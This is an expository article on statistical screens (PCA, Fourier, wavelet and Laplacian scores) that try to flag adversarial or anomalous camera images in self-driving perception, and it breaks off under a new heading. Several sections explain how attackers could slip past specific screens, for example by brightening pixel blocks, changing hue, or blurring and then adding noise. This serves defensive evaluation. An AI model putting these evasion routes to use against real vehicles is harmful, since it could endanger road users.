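# Spectral and variance-based detection of anomalous camera inputs in vehicle perception

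## What the detectors are for and how they are judged

A self-driving vehicle gets much of its information about the road from cameras. Software, now mostly neural networks trained on example images, turns each camera image into a list of objects or directly into a driving decision. These networks do well on images that resemble their training data, but they can fail on scenes unlike any in that data and on images that an attacker has altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice.

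One way to handle anomalous camera inputs is to check each image before the rest of the system relies on it. A screen is a detector that computes a score from an image, or from the features that a network extracts from it, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score may measure how much of the image's energy lies in principal components that normal images hardly use. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a data set varies, ordered from most variance to least. Other scores measure the image's frequency content, or how much brightness varies within small neighbourhoods. These simple scores take little computation, and engineers can add them to a driving system without retraining it. How well they protect a vehicle depends on the attacker one assumes and the test one runs.

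### From the camera frame to the brake

In the classic modular design, which Kapse (2026) describes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a camera frame is processed in five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. When a street scene includes a stop sign, the camera delivers a grid of pixel values. An object detector, which is the perception model for this task, draws a rectangle round the sign and attaches a label and a confidence score. A tracker links the rectangle to those in earlier frames, so that one missed frame does not erase the sign. The planner then sets a stopping point, and the controller applies the brakes. Errors in one stage can affect the later ones. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Other sensors are of limited help here. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial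 Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) notes that only the camera can read signs, lane markings and the colours of traffic lights.

An end-to-end driving model combines these stages in one learned system. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system trained to produce a driving output, which may be steering and throttle, a series of waypoints or a whole trajectory. Carmakers are moving toward this approach; *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) mentions joint ventures between Rivian and Volkswagen and between Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a single function that takes the readings of the cameras and other sensors at time t and returns three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. In the paper's simulator, this happens 20 times a second. Each output moves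 the vehicle and so changes the next frame, forming what engineers call a closed loop, in which a small error can grow.

The design of the driving system limits where a detector can be placed. A modular system exposes bounding boxes and labels that a detector can cross-check, while an end-to-end model may expose only internal features. A detector that checks the raw camera frame works with both because it needs only the image. Sahu and colleagues' detector is a small neural network rather than a simple statistic, but it also runs entirely outside the driving model, taking images from three cameras at two successive moments.

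An alarm is only as useful as the response to it. The fullest menu comes from Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, who put two monitors on the perception stage. One compares the object lists of several perception models and drops a model that strays too far from the rest. The other looks for objects unlike the training data, and its alarm switches the vehicle to a fallback that uses no learned model at all: it clusters LiDAR points (distance measurements by laser) and fits rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Either alarm also starts a recording for later training. If the vehicle cannot resolve the problem, a remote operator can step in, or the vehicle performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop. (Regulatory drafts have another name for this: a May 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, replaces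 the phrase in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".)

Each of these responses has drawbacks. A LiDAR fallback cannot read a stop sign, and a vehicle that halts in moving traffic creates a hazard. A false alarm therefore reduces safety as well as comfort.

### Perturbations, patches and strange scenes

The first source of trouble is the small digital perturbation. The attacker takes a clean image x and adds a pattern δ, so that the network receives x′ = x + δ. To keep the change inconspicuous the attacker accepts a bound ε (epsilon), most often under the so-called L-infinity norm:

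max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, over all pixel values i.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Sahu and colleagues use bounds of 4 and 8. Chen and colleagues use 16, which would let the same value range from 104 to 136; they write it as 16/255 because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. The bound applies to each value separately, so every pixel in the frame may change by the full amount at once. It does not restrict the pattern these changes form, which is what a spectral screen responds to.

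Image changes kept within a small bound can still greatly reduce an object detector's accuracy. Chen and colleagues ran 40 rounds of projected gradient descent, which nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error, then trims the result back inside the bound. On 1,000 driving images, this lowered one object detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it finds objects, from 30.2 to 0.18.

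This requires the attacker to be able to write to the image data somewhere between the lens and the network. A visible patch, which is a pattern on a sticker or sign, needs no such access. It is confined to one region but can take any colour there, so ε does not constrain it in the same way. According to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), attackers prepare patches for the street by optimising over simulated changes of lighting and viewing angle, favouring colours that a printer can reproduce, and penalising abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture well. Penalising these jumps makes the patch smoother, which leaves less fine detail for a detector to find. The patch may cause the network to miss an object, detect one that does not exist, or assign a wrong label.

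Attackers can also interfere with the camera itself. Sahu and colleagues simulate an acoustic attack that blurs the picture by disturbing the image stabiliser's motion sensors, and an electromagnetic attack that injects coloured strips into the image as it travels from the sensor to the processor. Blur removes detail and sharp-edged strips add it, so an alarm that sounds only for too much detail could catch the strips but would miss the blur.

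The last case is an unusual scene with no attacker. Aslam and colleagues mention a billboard with a picture of a car on it, which a perception model may mistake for a real car, and this may trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre. An adversarial input is an image that someone has deliberately altered to make a perception model give a wrong output. An anomalous input is an image unlike the data used to build the system, whether or not anyone intended it. The categories overlap, but an input can belong to just one of them. A slightly altered picture of an ordinary street can look statistically normal and still cause the model to make an error, while a street under heavy snow can be far from the training data even though the model processes it correctly. A detector measures how unusual an input is, so it catches errors only when they occur on unusual inputs.

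### What the attacker knows

Studies of attacks often classify attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Nguyen and colleagues define these terms by whether the attacker knows everything, something or nothing about the perception model's structure and parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) separately sets out three levels of knowledge about the detector.

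- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector is present and aims only at the perception model.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows which type of detector is in place and how its builders trained it, but has neither the finished detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector down to its parameters and designs an image that misleads the model and passes the detector together.

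An attacker with zero knowledge is also called an "unaware attacker". An attacker at either of the higher levels is adaptive if they take the detector into account when designing the attack. An attacker with limited knowledge usually trains a substitute detector on similar data and creates an image that defeats it, hoping that the same image will defeat the original.

An attacker's knowledge of the perception model is easily confused with its knowledge of the detector. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' main experiment is white-box, with full access to a perception model, but the attack optimises only that model's classification and localisation errors and includes no term for the detector. A detector that does well in this experiment has therefore passed a test against an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner treat this as the easiest test, one that any detector should pass before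 the others are worth running. Their own attacks that assumed some knowledge of the detector got past all ten detectors they studied.

Sahu and colleagues are less concerned about adaptive attacks, which they argue may require too much computation and access to be practical against a real-time system. This argument is somewhat persuasive for perturbations that an attacker must compute afresh for each frame, but much less so for a printed patch, which an attacker can prepare over weeks. Secrecy also provides little protection when the detector is a simple statistic, because an attacker with a public collection of driving images can probably estimate much the same principal components as the defender.

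### Scores, thresholds and coverage

A detector gives each image a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of normal images that do. If a higher score means a more suspicious image, lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate can't be interpreted without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Accuracy, the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly, is not much more informative on its own. Carlini and Wagner note that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it never flags a normal image, but worthless if it flags many. They ask for at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which for a camera at 20 frames a second would still mean one false alarm every five seconds on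 average.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUC makes detectors easy to compare, but it gives weight to thresholds with false positive rates too high for use in any vehicle.

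Averaging over attack types carries a different risk. In a hypothetical test, two detectors, A and B, each flag 10 of 1,000 normal images, a false positive rate of 1%. A tester then shows both detectors 100 images of each of five altered types.

| Type of image | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation, ε = 4 | 96 | 78 |
| Perturbation, ε = 8 | 98 | 78 |
| Perturbation, ε = 16 | 100 | 78 |
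| Coloured strips | 96 | 78 |
| Blur | 0 | 78 |
| All 500 images | 390 (78%) | 390 (78%) |

Both screens have an average true positive rate of 78%. An attacker who discovers the gap in A will use blur and succeed every time, whereas against B no type of anomaly has more than a 22% chance of success per image. An average AUC can hide the same gap. If A gives every blurred image a lower score than any normal one, its AUC for blur is 0. With 0.99 for each of the other types, the overall AUC is about 0.79, which makes A look mediocre when it is excellent on every type but blur. The average also hides that a second alarm, for suspiciously low scores, might easily close the gap.

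Detection coverage is the set of attack or anomaly types that a detector catches at a stated false positive rate. Reporting coverage also requires a minimum detection rate for counting a type as caught. If the minimum is 95%, detector A covers four of the five types and detector B covers none, but at 75%, B covers all five.

Real detectors show the same effect. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) tested a detector called feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They attacked image classifiers with four objectives in turn, each a different quantity for the attacker to maximise. For attacks under the L1 norm, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, the detector's AUC was about 0.93 for three objectives and 0.735 for the fourth, which pushes images towards the region where the classifier is least certain. The average of the four is 0.88. Granese and colleagues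 prefer a stricter rule, which counts the detector as successful on an image only if it flags every successful attack on that image. Under this rule the AUC was 0.754, and the false positive rate needed to catch 95% of attacks was 65%, compared with about 25% for the most common objective alone. Even the strict rule covers only the attacks tested, and none of these attacks used knowledge of the detector.

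### Different tests, different questions

A result on single images may not carry over to driving. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed this for attacks in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often object detectors still found the sign at each distance. They then fed those rates into a simulated vehicle with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The strongest pattern had an average success rate of 71.2% against its object detector, yet none of the patterns made the vehicle run past the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The attacks worked mostly at long range, and the tracker had already registered the sign before the vehicle reached its minimum braking distance.

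This does not prove that such attacks are harmless. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns to account for the vehicle's braking, the violation rate rose by around 70%. Sahu and colleagues simulated other attacks on two end-to-end models. The driving score fell by up to 99%, and even intermittent perturbations caused severe failures. A closed loop can dampen errors or amplify them, and tests on still images do not show which will happen.

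The same caution applies to screens. Researchers can work out mathematically which changes affect a statistic and which don't before collecting any images. With a fixed image set, they can measure false positive and false negative rates for the attacks they chose, but usually only for an attacker who is unaware of the screen. Testing whether the statistic is hard to evade requires an attacker who adapts to it. Simulation can also show whether an alarm arrives in time for the vehicle to brake. Footage from ordinary driving contains no attacks, so it can't provide a true positive rate, but it tests the screen on tunnels, rain and low sun in the proportions a vehicle encounters them. Physical trials include the effects of the printer, the lens and the road surface. They are also the most expensive tests, which is the reason Sahu and colleagues give for using a simulator.

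## What the mathematics predicts

Each of these screens is a short formula, so we can work out on paper how much a given change to an image will alter the score, if at all.

### From normal images to a score

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built an early spectral screen from principal component analysis (PCA). Treat each normal image as a list x of n numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784, and a colour image of 32 by 32 has n = 3,072. Average N such images to get the mean μ, then compute the covariance matrix

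C = (1/N) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)(xⱼ − μ)ᵀ.

The entry of the covariance matrix C in row a and column b measures how much the values of pixels a and b rise and fall together. The eigenvectors uᵢ of C, which satisfy C uᵢ = λᵢ uᵢ, are the principal components, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the normal images along uᵢ. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so the components with large variance are broad patterns of light and dark. The components with small variance are mostly fine pixel-to-pixel alternations, which normal images hardly contain.

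For a new image, project it onto each component and whiten the result, that is, divide it by the standard deviation of the normal data:

cᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ), wᵢ = cᵢ / √λᵢ.

Over the normal images every wᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. The score is the variance of the late whitened coefficients within the one image,

v(x) = (1/k) Σ (wᵢ − w̄)², over the last k components,

where w̄ is their average. An unusually high v raises the alarm. Where "late" begins is a choice. Hendrycks and Gimpel started at the 700th coefficient of 784 for MNIST (small handwritten digits), at the 2,500th for CIFAR-10 and at the 10,000th for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs.

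Because all the steps before the variance are linear, adding a perturbation δ shifts each whitened coefficient by uᵢᵀδ / √λᵢ, whatever the image was. In an example with three components, the variances in normal data are 100, 4 and 0.01, and the image starts at the mean.

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation | Whitened coefficient after a change of 0.5 | Change that gives a whitened coefficient of 5 |
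| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The same change of 0.5 is negligible along component 1 but five standard deviations along component 3. This makes the screen sensitive to small changes along component 3, but it can miss much larger ones along component 1. If the screen uses only component 3, even a change of 50 along component 1 has no effect on the score. An attacker also doesn't have to avoid component 3 entirely. For example, a change of 0.49 along component 1 and 0.1 along component 3 has a total length of about 0.5, but its largest whitened coefficient is 1, which is ordinary.

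The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount ε in a single step, so the squared length of the change is nε². If the pattern of ups and downs is unrelated to the principal components, each component receives about ε² of that squared length. The change then stands out wherever √λᵢ is smaller than ε, which is most likely in the late components because their λᵢ are the smallest. Real attack patterns have some structure, so this is only an estimate, but it predicts that an attack that takes one large step will be easier to detect than one that takes many small steps and stops as soon as the model errs.

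Sensor noise limits the screen's sensitivity. Independent noise with standard deviation σ adds σ² to every eigenvalue, so no component of a real camera's images has a variance below σ². Averaging over many coefficients recovers some sensitivity. For the 573 late coefficients of CIFAR-10, assuming independent, normally distributed values, v has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/573), or 0.06. A rise of 0.18 is then three standard deviations. Where noise dominates the late components, a perturbation spread evenly over all of them produces that rise once ε reaches about 0.42σ, so in theory the screen can detect a perturbation less than half the size of the noise. In practice, the threshold has to be higher because a busy scene can raise many coefficients at once.

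### Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction residual

Adding up all the squared whitened coefficients gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, the standard measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data when each direction counts in proportion to its spread:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) = Σ wᵢ², over all n components.

The PCA screen is close to this distance with the leading terms left out. Omitting them makes the score more sensitive to fine-grained attacks but leaves the leading directions unchecked. Under the same assumptions, the CIFAR-10 perturbation that raised the late variance by three standard deviations would raise the full D² by only about 1.3 standard deviations, because some 2,500 other coefficients add random variation.

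The variance v also differs from D² in that it subtracts the average, so adding 5 to every late coefficient leaves v unchanged but would raise D² sharply. An attack is unlikely to shift all the late coefficients equally by accident, but an adaptive attacker could do so deliberately. Using the mean of the squares instead of the variance would remove this weakness.

A single centre also fits some data poorly. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known detector by Lee and co-workers that fits a separate Gaussian distribution to each class of object and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one.

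The reconstruction residual skips the whitening. Keep the q leading components, rebuild the image from them, and measure the length of what is missing:

e(x) = ‖U_q U_qᵀ(x − μ) − (x − μ)‖,

where U_q holds the q components side by side. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that this equals the length of the image's projection onto the discarded components, so e² is the sum of the discarded cᵢ².

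With three components and q = 2, a change of 0.5 along component 3 is easy to detect because it gives a residual of 0.5, against a typical 0.1. With q = 1, the residual misses the same change. The squared residual of a normal image then averages 4.01, nearly all of it from component 2, and the change raises that average to 4.26, which is well within ordinary variation. The whitened sum of squares over the same two components would rise from 2 to 27. But whitening also turns trivial changes into very large scores when it divides by a standard deviation near zero. In MNIST, the border pixels are black in almost every image, so a faint grey there can produce an alarm that has little to do with attacks on road scenes.

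### Kernel PCA

Fang and colleagues looked for unfamiliar images rather than attacks, and they worked on features instead of pixels. The features are the list z of numbers that a classifier computes just before its final layer. Earlier researchers had found that the plain PCA residual separates normal from unfamiliar features poorly. Fang and colleagues suspect that no flat subspace can contain one group and exclude the other, so they use kernel PCA, which applies a non-linear mapping Φ to z and then runs the steps above on Φ(z), with the residual as the score.

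Their simpler mapping, CoP (cosine mapping followed by PCA), divides each feature list by its own length:

Φ(z) = z / ‖z‖.

Scaling each feature vector to unit length keeps only its direction, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). Fang and colleagues took this step from a nearest-neighbour detector that is notably less accurate without it.

CoRP adds a second mapping, which preserves information about distance. It starts from the Gaussian kernel, a similarity between two points that falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart:

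k(z₁, z₂) = exp(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²).

With γ = 1, two points 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.99, and two points 2 apart, the most that two lists of length 1 can be, have 0.02. The exact mapping behind this kernel has infinitely many dimensions. Random Fourier features approximate it with M cosines,

φᵢ(z) = √(2/M) · cos(ωᵢᵀz + uᵢ), i = 1, …, M,

where the computer draws each entry of ωᵢ once from a bell curve with standard deviation √(2γ), and each uᵢ evenly between 0 and 2π. (This uᵢ is a random offset, unrelated to the principal components.) Multiplying the mapped lists of two points entry by entry and adding up gives approximately k(z₁, z₂). CoRP first scales z to length 1, then applies the cosines, then runs PCA.

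The gain is mainly in storage and computing time. Classic kernel PCA compares every training image with every other, which requires a table of about 1.6 trillion entries for the 1,281,167 images in the ImageNet training set. CoRP with 4,096 cosines needs about 29 MiB of storage and 0.086 milliseconds per image, against roughly 20 GiB and 16 milliseconds for the nearest-neighbour detector on the same machine. Fang and colleagues chose both kernels by hand and tuned their parameters carefully. A Gaussian kernel without the cosine step performed badly.

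The blind spot of a feature-based screen differs from that of a pixel-based one. A pixel change that leaves z alone also leaves the classifier's answer alone, since the final layer depends on nothing else. Scaling z up or down, which CoP cannot register, usually keeps the same label on top as well. What remains is the case where the attacker moves the features of a stop sign to where the features of speed-limit signs normally lie. They then fit the principal components of normal data, and the residual is small although the label is wrong. How easily pixel changes can achieve this depends on the network, and no simple formula gives the answer. (Sahu and colleagues later tried CoP and CoRP on simulated driving images, with very uneven results across attacks.)

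### Fourier magnitudes

PCA on raw pixels becomes impractical at camera resolution. A colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 6.2 million values, and its covariance matrix would have some 39 trillion entries. A fixed set of patterns avoids the problem. The two-dimensional Fourier transform writes an N-by-N image channel X as a sum of waves:

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · exp(−2πi(lm + kn)/N), over all pixels (m, n).

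Each F(l, k) is a complex number. Its magnitude √(Re² + Im²) measures the strength of one wave, and its phase determines where the wave's crests are. These waves would be principal components if images had the same statistics everywhere in the frame and wrapped round at the edges. Road footage doesn't meet these conditions because it has sky above and tarmac below, so the Fourier spectrum only approximates the PCA spectrum, though it takes little computation.

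Small pixel changes that form a regular pattern across an image can add up to a large Fourier coefficient, which makes the perturbation visible in the spectrum even when no single pixel looks odd. For example, a row of four equal pixels, (5, 5, 5, 5), has Fourier magnitudes (20, 0, 0, 0). Adding the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) changes them to (20, 0, 4, 0), so the whole change appears in one coefficient that was previously zero. In a 32-by-32 image, a regular pattern like this with amplitude ε gives a coefficient of 1,024ε, whereas random changes of the same size give about 32ε in each coefficient.

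Harder and colleagues train a separate detector for each attack on pairs of normal and attacked images, rather than comparing images with a model of normal ones. Each detector is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the magnitudes of all 3,072 coefficients of a CIFAR-sized colour image and converts it to a probability. The weights therefore reflect the attack used in training, and an attack with a different spectrum may change the weighted sum in the wrong direction or not at all.

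Magnitudes also discard position, so an attacker who changes only the phases can produce an entirely different picture with the same score. For small patches, a more practical problem is that their signal is diluted. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers about 0.12% of a 1,920-by-1,080 frame, and its energy spreads over many waves that also make up the rest of the scene.

### The wavelet pyramid and its bound

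Wavelets keep track of position. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, chose the simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, for that reason. The transform cuts the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. For a block with a and b on top and c and d below, it computes

- an approximation, A = (a + b + c + d)/2;
- a left-to-right detail, (b + d − a − c)/2;
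- a top-to-bottom detail, (c + d − a − b)/2;
- a diagonal detail, (a + d − b − c)/2.

A block with pixel values 100 and 104 in both rows has an approximation A = 204, a left-to-right detail of 4, and zero for the other two details. The approximations form an image of half the width and height, and repeating the step on that image gives level 2, then level 3, each covering coarser structure. At each level i, Zhang and colleagues combine a block's three details into one amplitude Dᵢ, the square root of the sum of their squares. They average Dᵢ over neighbouring blocks and blur the regions where the average exceeds a threshold of 2ⁱ⁻¹θ before the object detector runs. They set θ to 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and used up to three levels.

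They also prove a bound. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the detail amplitude of the change at level i is at most 2ⁱε. There is a short way to see this. The four formulas above preserve squared length, so

A² + D² = a² + b² + c² + d².

If none of the four inputs exceeds ε in size, the right-hand side is at most 4ε², so neither A nor D can exceed 2ε. The approximations are the inputs to the next level, so the limit doubles at each level.

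On a flat grey surface, a perturbation cannot trigger the mask at any level if the bound 2ⁱε is no greater than the threshold 2ⁱ⁻¹θ, which means ε ≤ θ/2 = 0.085, or about 21 steps on the usual scale of 255. The common test perturbations of 4, 8 and 16 steps are all below this limit. Zhang and colleagues are aware of this weakness. They pair the mask with adversarial training, which trains the object detector on attacked images so that it resists small perturbations, and one of their adaptive attacks confines a patch to a brightness range of width θ.

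A change with small detail amplitudes can still be a large change in the pixels. Brightening every pixel by 100 steps, for example, gives a change whose details are zero at every level. Zhang and colleagues note themselves, when they set the thresholds, that a constant signal of value c has an approximation of 2c and no details. Yet in arguing for this pairing, they infer that small detail amplitudes mean a small pixel change, so that adversarial training can handle whatever the mask misses. They proved only the converse, that a small pixel change has small detail amplitudes.

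Many non-uniform changes in brightness also leave the details unchanged. With three levels, the details depend only on differences within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so an attacker with digital access can brighten each block by any amount without changing the details at all, as long as no pixel hits the limits of its range. An image of 416 by 416 pixels, the size Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, has 2,704 of these blocks. A printed pattern would rarely line up with the pixel grid and would produce some detail at its edges, so this method is mainly a digital threat. Changes of hue do not depend on alignment, and they have no effect on any level if the grey value stays constant, because Zhang and colleagues convert the image to grey before the transform.

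Conversely, small details guarantee a small pixel change only if the last approximation is also small, because the squared size of a change equals the sum of its squared details over all levels plus the square of its last approximation. The mask does not limit the approximation, so perturbations far larger than those the adversarial training covered can pass it. The bound does not determine whether these perturbations fool the trained detector.

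### Blur and unstable predictions

The variance of the Laplacian is older than adversarial attacks and comes from the measurement of focus. The Laplacian of an image compares each pixel with its neighbours; a common version adds the four adjacent values and subtracts four times the centre. Sahu and colleagues used the form

φ = Σ (ΔI − mean of ΔI)², summed over a neighbourhood,

where ΔI is the Laplacian at each pixel. Dividing by the number of pixels turns the sum into a variance.

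The variance of second differences measures blur, as a single row of pixels can illustrate. A sharp edge, (0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100), has second differences of 0, 100, −100 and 0 at its four inner pixels, with a variance of 5,000. Blurring the edge to (0, 0, 30, 70, 100, 100) keeps the brightness on either side the same but changes the differences to 30, 10, −10 and −30, which reduces the variance tenfold to 500.

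Unlike blur, noise raises the score. Independent noise of variance σ² adds 20σ² to the variance of the two-dimensional Laplacian, since the squared weights (four ones and a sixteen) add up to 20. A checkerboard perturbation of ±8 adds about 4,096 on average. Even if the detector flags both low and high scores, an attacker can blur an image and then add a little noise to bring the score back to normal. The score also depends on the scene, with a bare tunnel wall scoring low even in perfect focus and a hedge scoring high.

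A detector can also measure the variance of the model's outputs. It runs the model several times on the same image, each time adding a little random noise or switching off a random part of the network (dropout), and computes the variance of the results. If five runs return confidences of 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97 for a stop sign, the variance is 0.00004. Confidences of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.068, over a thousand times as much. Harder and colleagues mention a detector by Feinman and co-workers that relies on the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network, and dropout is a common way to approximate such a network.

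For small input noise of variance σ², the variance of an output f is roughly σ²‖∇f(x)‖², where ∇f is the gradient, the rate at which f changes with each pixel. The score therefore measures how sharply the model's output changes around the image. Many attacks stop just past the boundary between two answers, where the output often changes sharply. If an attack continues until the model is steadily and confidently wrong, the output changes less around the image and the variance drops again. Computing the score also takes several runs of the model per image, so it requires more computation than the other statistics.

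### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

The blind spots described so far belong to particular formulas, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a result that applies to every detector. He treats a detector as a classifier that may either label an image or reject it. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr proves that anyone who has such a robust detector can build a classifier that never rejects and that correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

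The construction first runs the detector on a possibly altered image x̂ and uses the label if the detector returns one. If the detector rejects x̂, the construction searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search always finds an image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and so at most ε from x. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the label of x′ is correct. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

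Conversely, a second theorem shows that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. The proof uses a point halfway between two images, which exists for the usual ways of measuring pixel changes. This detector may reject some clean images that the classifier labelled correctly.

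Tramèr uses the first theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors. He calculated the classifier accuracy that each detector's results would imply if those results held against every perturbation of the stated size. For 12 of the detectors, the implied accuracy was far above the best anyone had achieved. One of the 12 is Hendrycks and Gimpel's, whose results on photographs at ε = 10/255 would imply a classifier with at least 76% accuracy at ε = 5/255, where the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 30%. Most of the 14 groups had tested only fixed attacks but drew conclusions about all attacks.

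Tramèr acknowledges that the classifier constructed in the theorem is inefficient. If the detector is a neural network, finding a nearby image that it accepts can take an impractical amount of computation. One could therefore accept a detector's claim but argue that it implies only an impractically slow classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation to gain robustness, and that the limiting factor seems to be training data, which his construction does not increase.

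The simplest screens set an upper threshold on the late-component variance, the reconstruction residual or the wavelet amplitudes. The images that pass such a threshold form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two passing images also passes. Computers can therefore find a passing image close to a given one by routine optimisation. If a PCA screen and its classifier were robust together at ε, engineers could build a practical classifier robust at ε/2 by removing the excess from the late components and classifying what is left. This is a form of denoising, which Tramèr lists among the simple defences known to be ineffective. A robust PCA screen is therefore very unlikely with today's classifiers, although the mathematics does not rule it out.

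The proof also requires that the distance from x to x′ never exceed the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′. Pixel bounds satisfy this, but patch size, counted in adjoining pixels, does not, because two small patches in opposite corners do not make one patch of twice the size. The theorem therefore does not cover patches, and whether a similar result holds for them is an open question. The theorem also assumes one label per image, while an object detector returns a list of boxes. Finally, it concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out catching every image from an attacker who is unaware of the detector.

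### Fooling the model inside the blind spot

A blind spot matters only if changes within it cause the model to make mistakes. For small changes, this depends on the gradient of the model's error. In the three-component example, if the error rises at rates of 3, 4 and 12 per unit of change along components 1, 2 and 3, the steepest possible rise is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 per unit. An attacker who avoids component 3 is left with √(9 + 16) = 5, and needs a change 2.6 times as large for the same effect. If the rates are instead 12, 4 and 3, avoiding component 3 reduces the slope by less than 3%, and the screen is hardly an obstacle. Which case applies depends on what the network has learned, and cannot be determined from the covariance of normal images. For larger changes, the gradient at the starting point no longer reliably predicts the error.

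Hendrycks and Gimpel made a first attempt to find out. They added two penalties to the attacker's objective,

−log(m + s − v) and −log(v − m + s),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the score v over clean images. The penalties grow without limit as v nears the edge of the band from m − s to m + s. Under this constraint their search produced no adversarial MNIST digit at all, and it failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that typical scores are hard to fake.

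That conclusion is weaker than the numbers make it look, because the search could have failed even if a successful attack exists. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of clean images would start outside the band, where the logarithms are undefined. The band is also stricter than necessary, because an attacker only needs a score below the alarm threshold to pass the screen. Carlini and Wagner concluded from their own attacks that researchers had been wrong to believe these properties were intrinsic to adversarial examples.

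## Image-set tests against unaware attackers

Before trying to evade their own screen, Hendrycks and Gimpel ran an easier test in which the attacker targeted only the classifier. They altered test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with two attacks. The fast gradient sign method shifted every pixel value by 10 out of 255 in a single step, and an iterative attack took repeated steps of 1. Both attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, and they kept an altered image only if the classifier gave that label a probability above 50%. They then compared the variance of the late whitened coefficients in altered and clean images.

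| Image set | Coefficients used | AUC, one large step | AUC, many small steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny-ImageNet | from the 10,000th | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | from the 2,500th | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| MNIST | from the 700th | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The single large step is easier to detect than small steps, as expected from the mathematics. Every image altered with one large step scored more than ten standard deviations from the average for clean images. The perfect MNIST result for small steps is weak evidence of how well detection would work on photographs, because the MNIST digits have black borders.

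An AUC of 0.928 is less impressive at a threshold that a vehicle could use. If the clean and attacked scores followed bell curves of equal width, this AUC would correspond to a true positive rate of only about 40% at a false positive rate of 1%. The real curves probably have different widths, so the true positive rate could be well above or below 40%. The choice of attack also makes detection easier, because reaching one particular wrong label with over 50% confidence usually takes a larger change to the image than reaching any wrong label, and many attackers would be satisfied with any wrong label.

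### Nudging the late components

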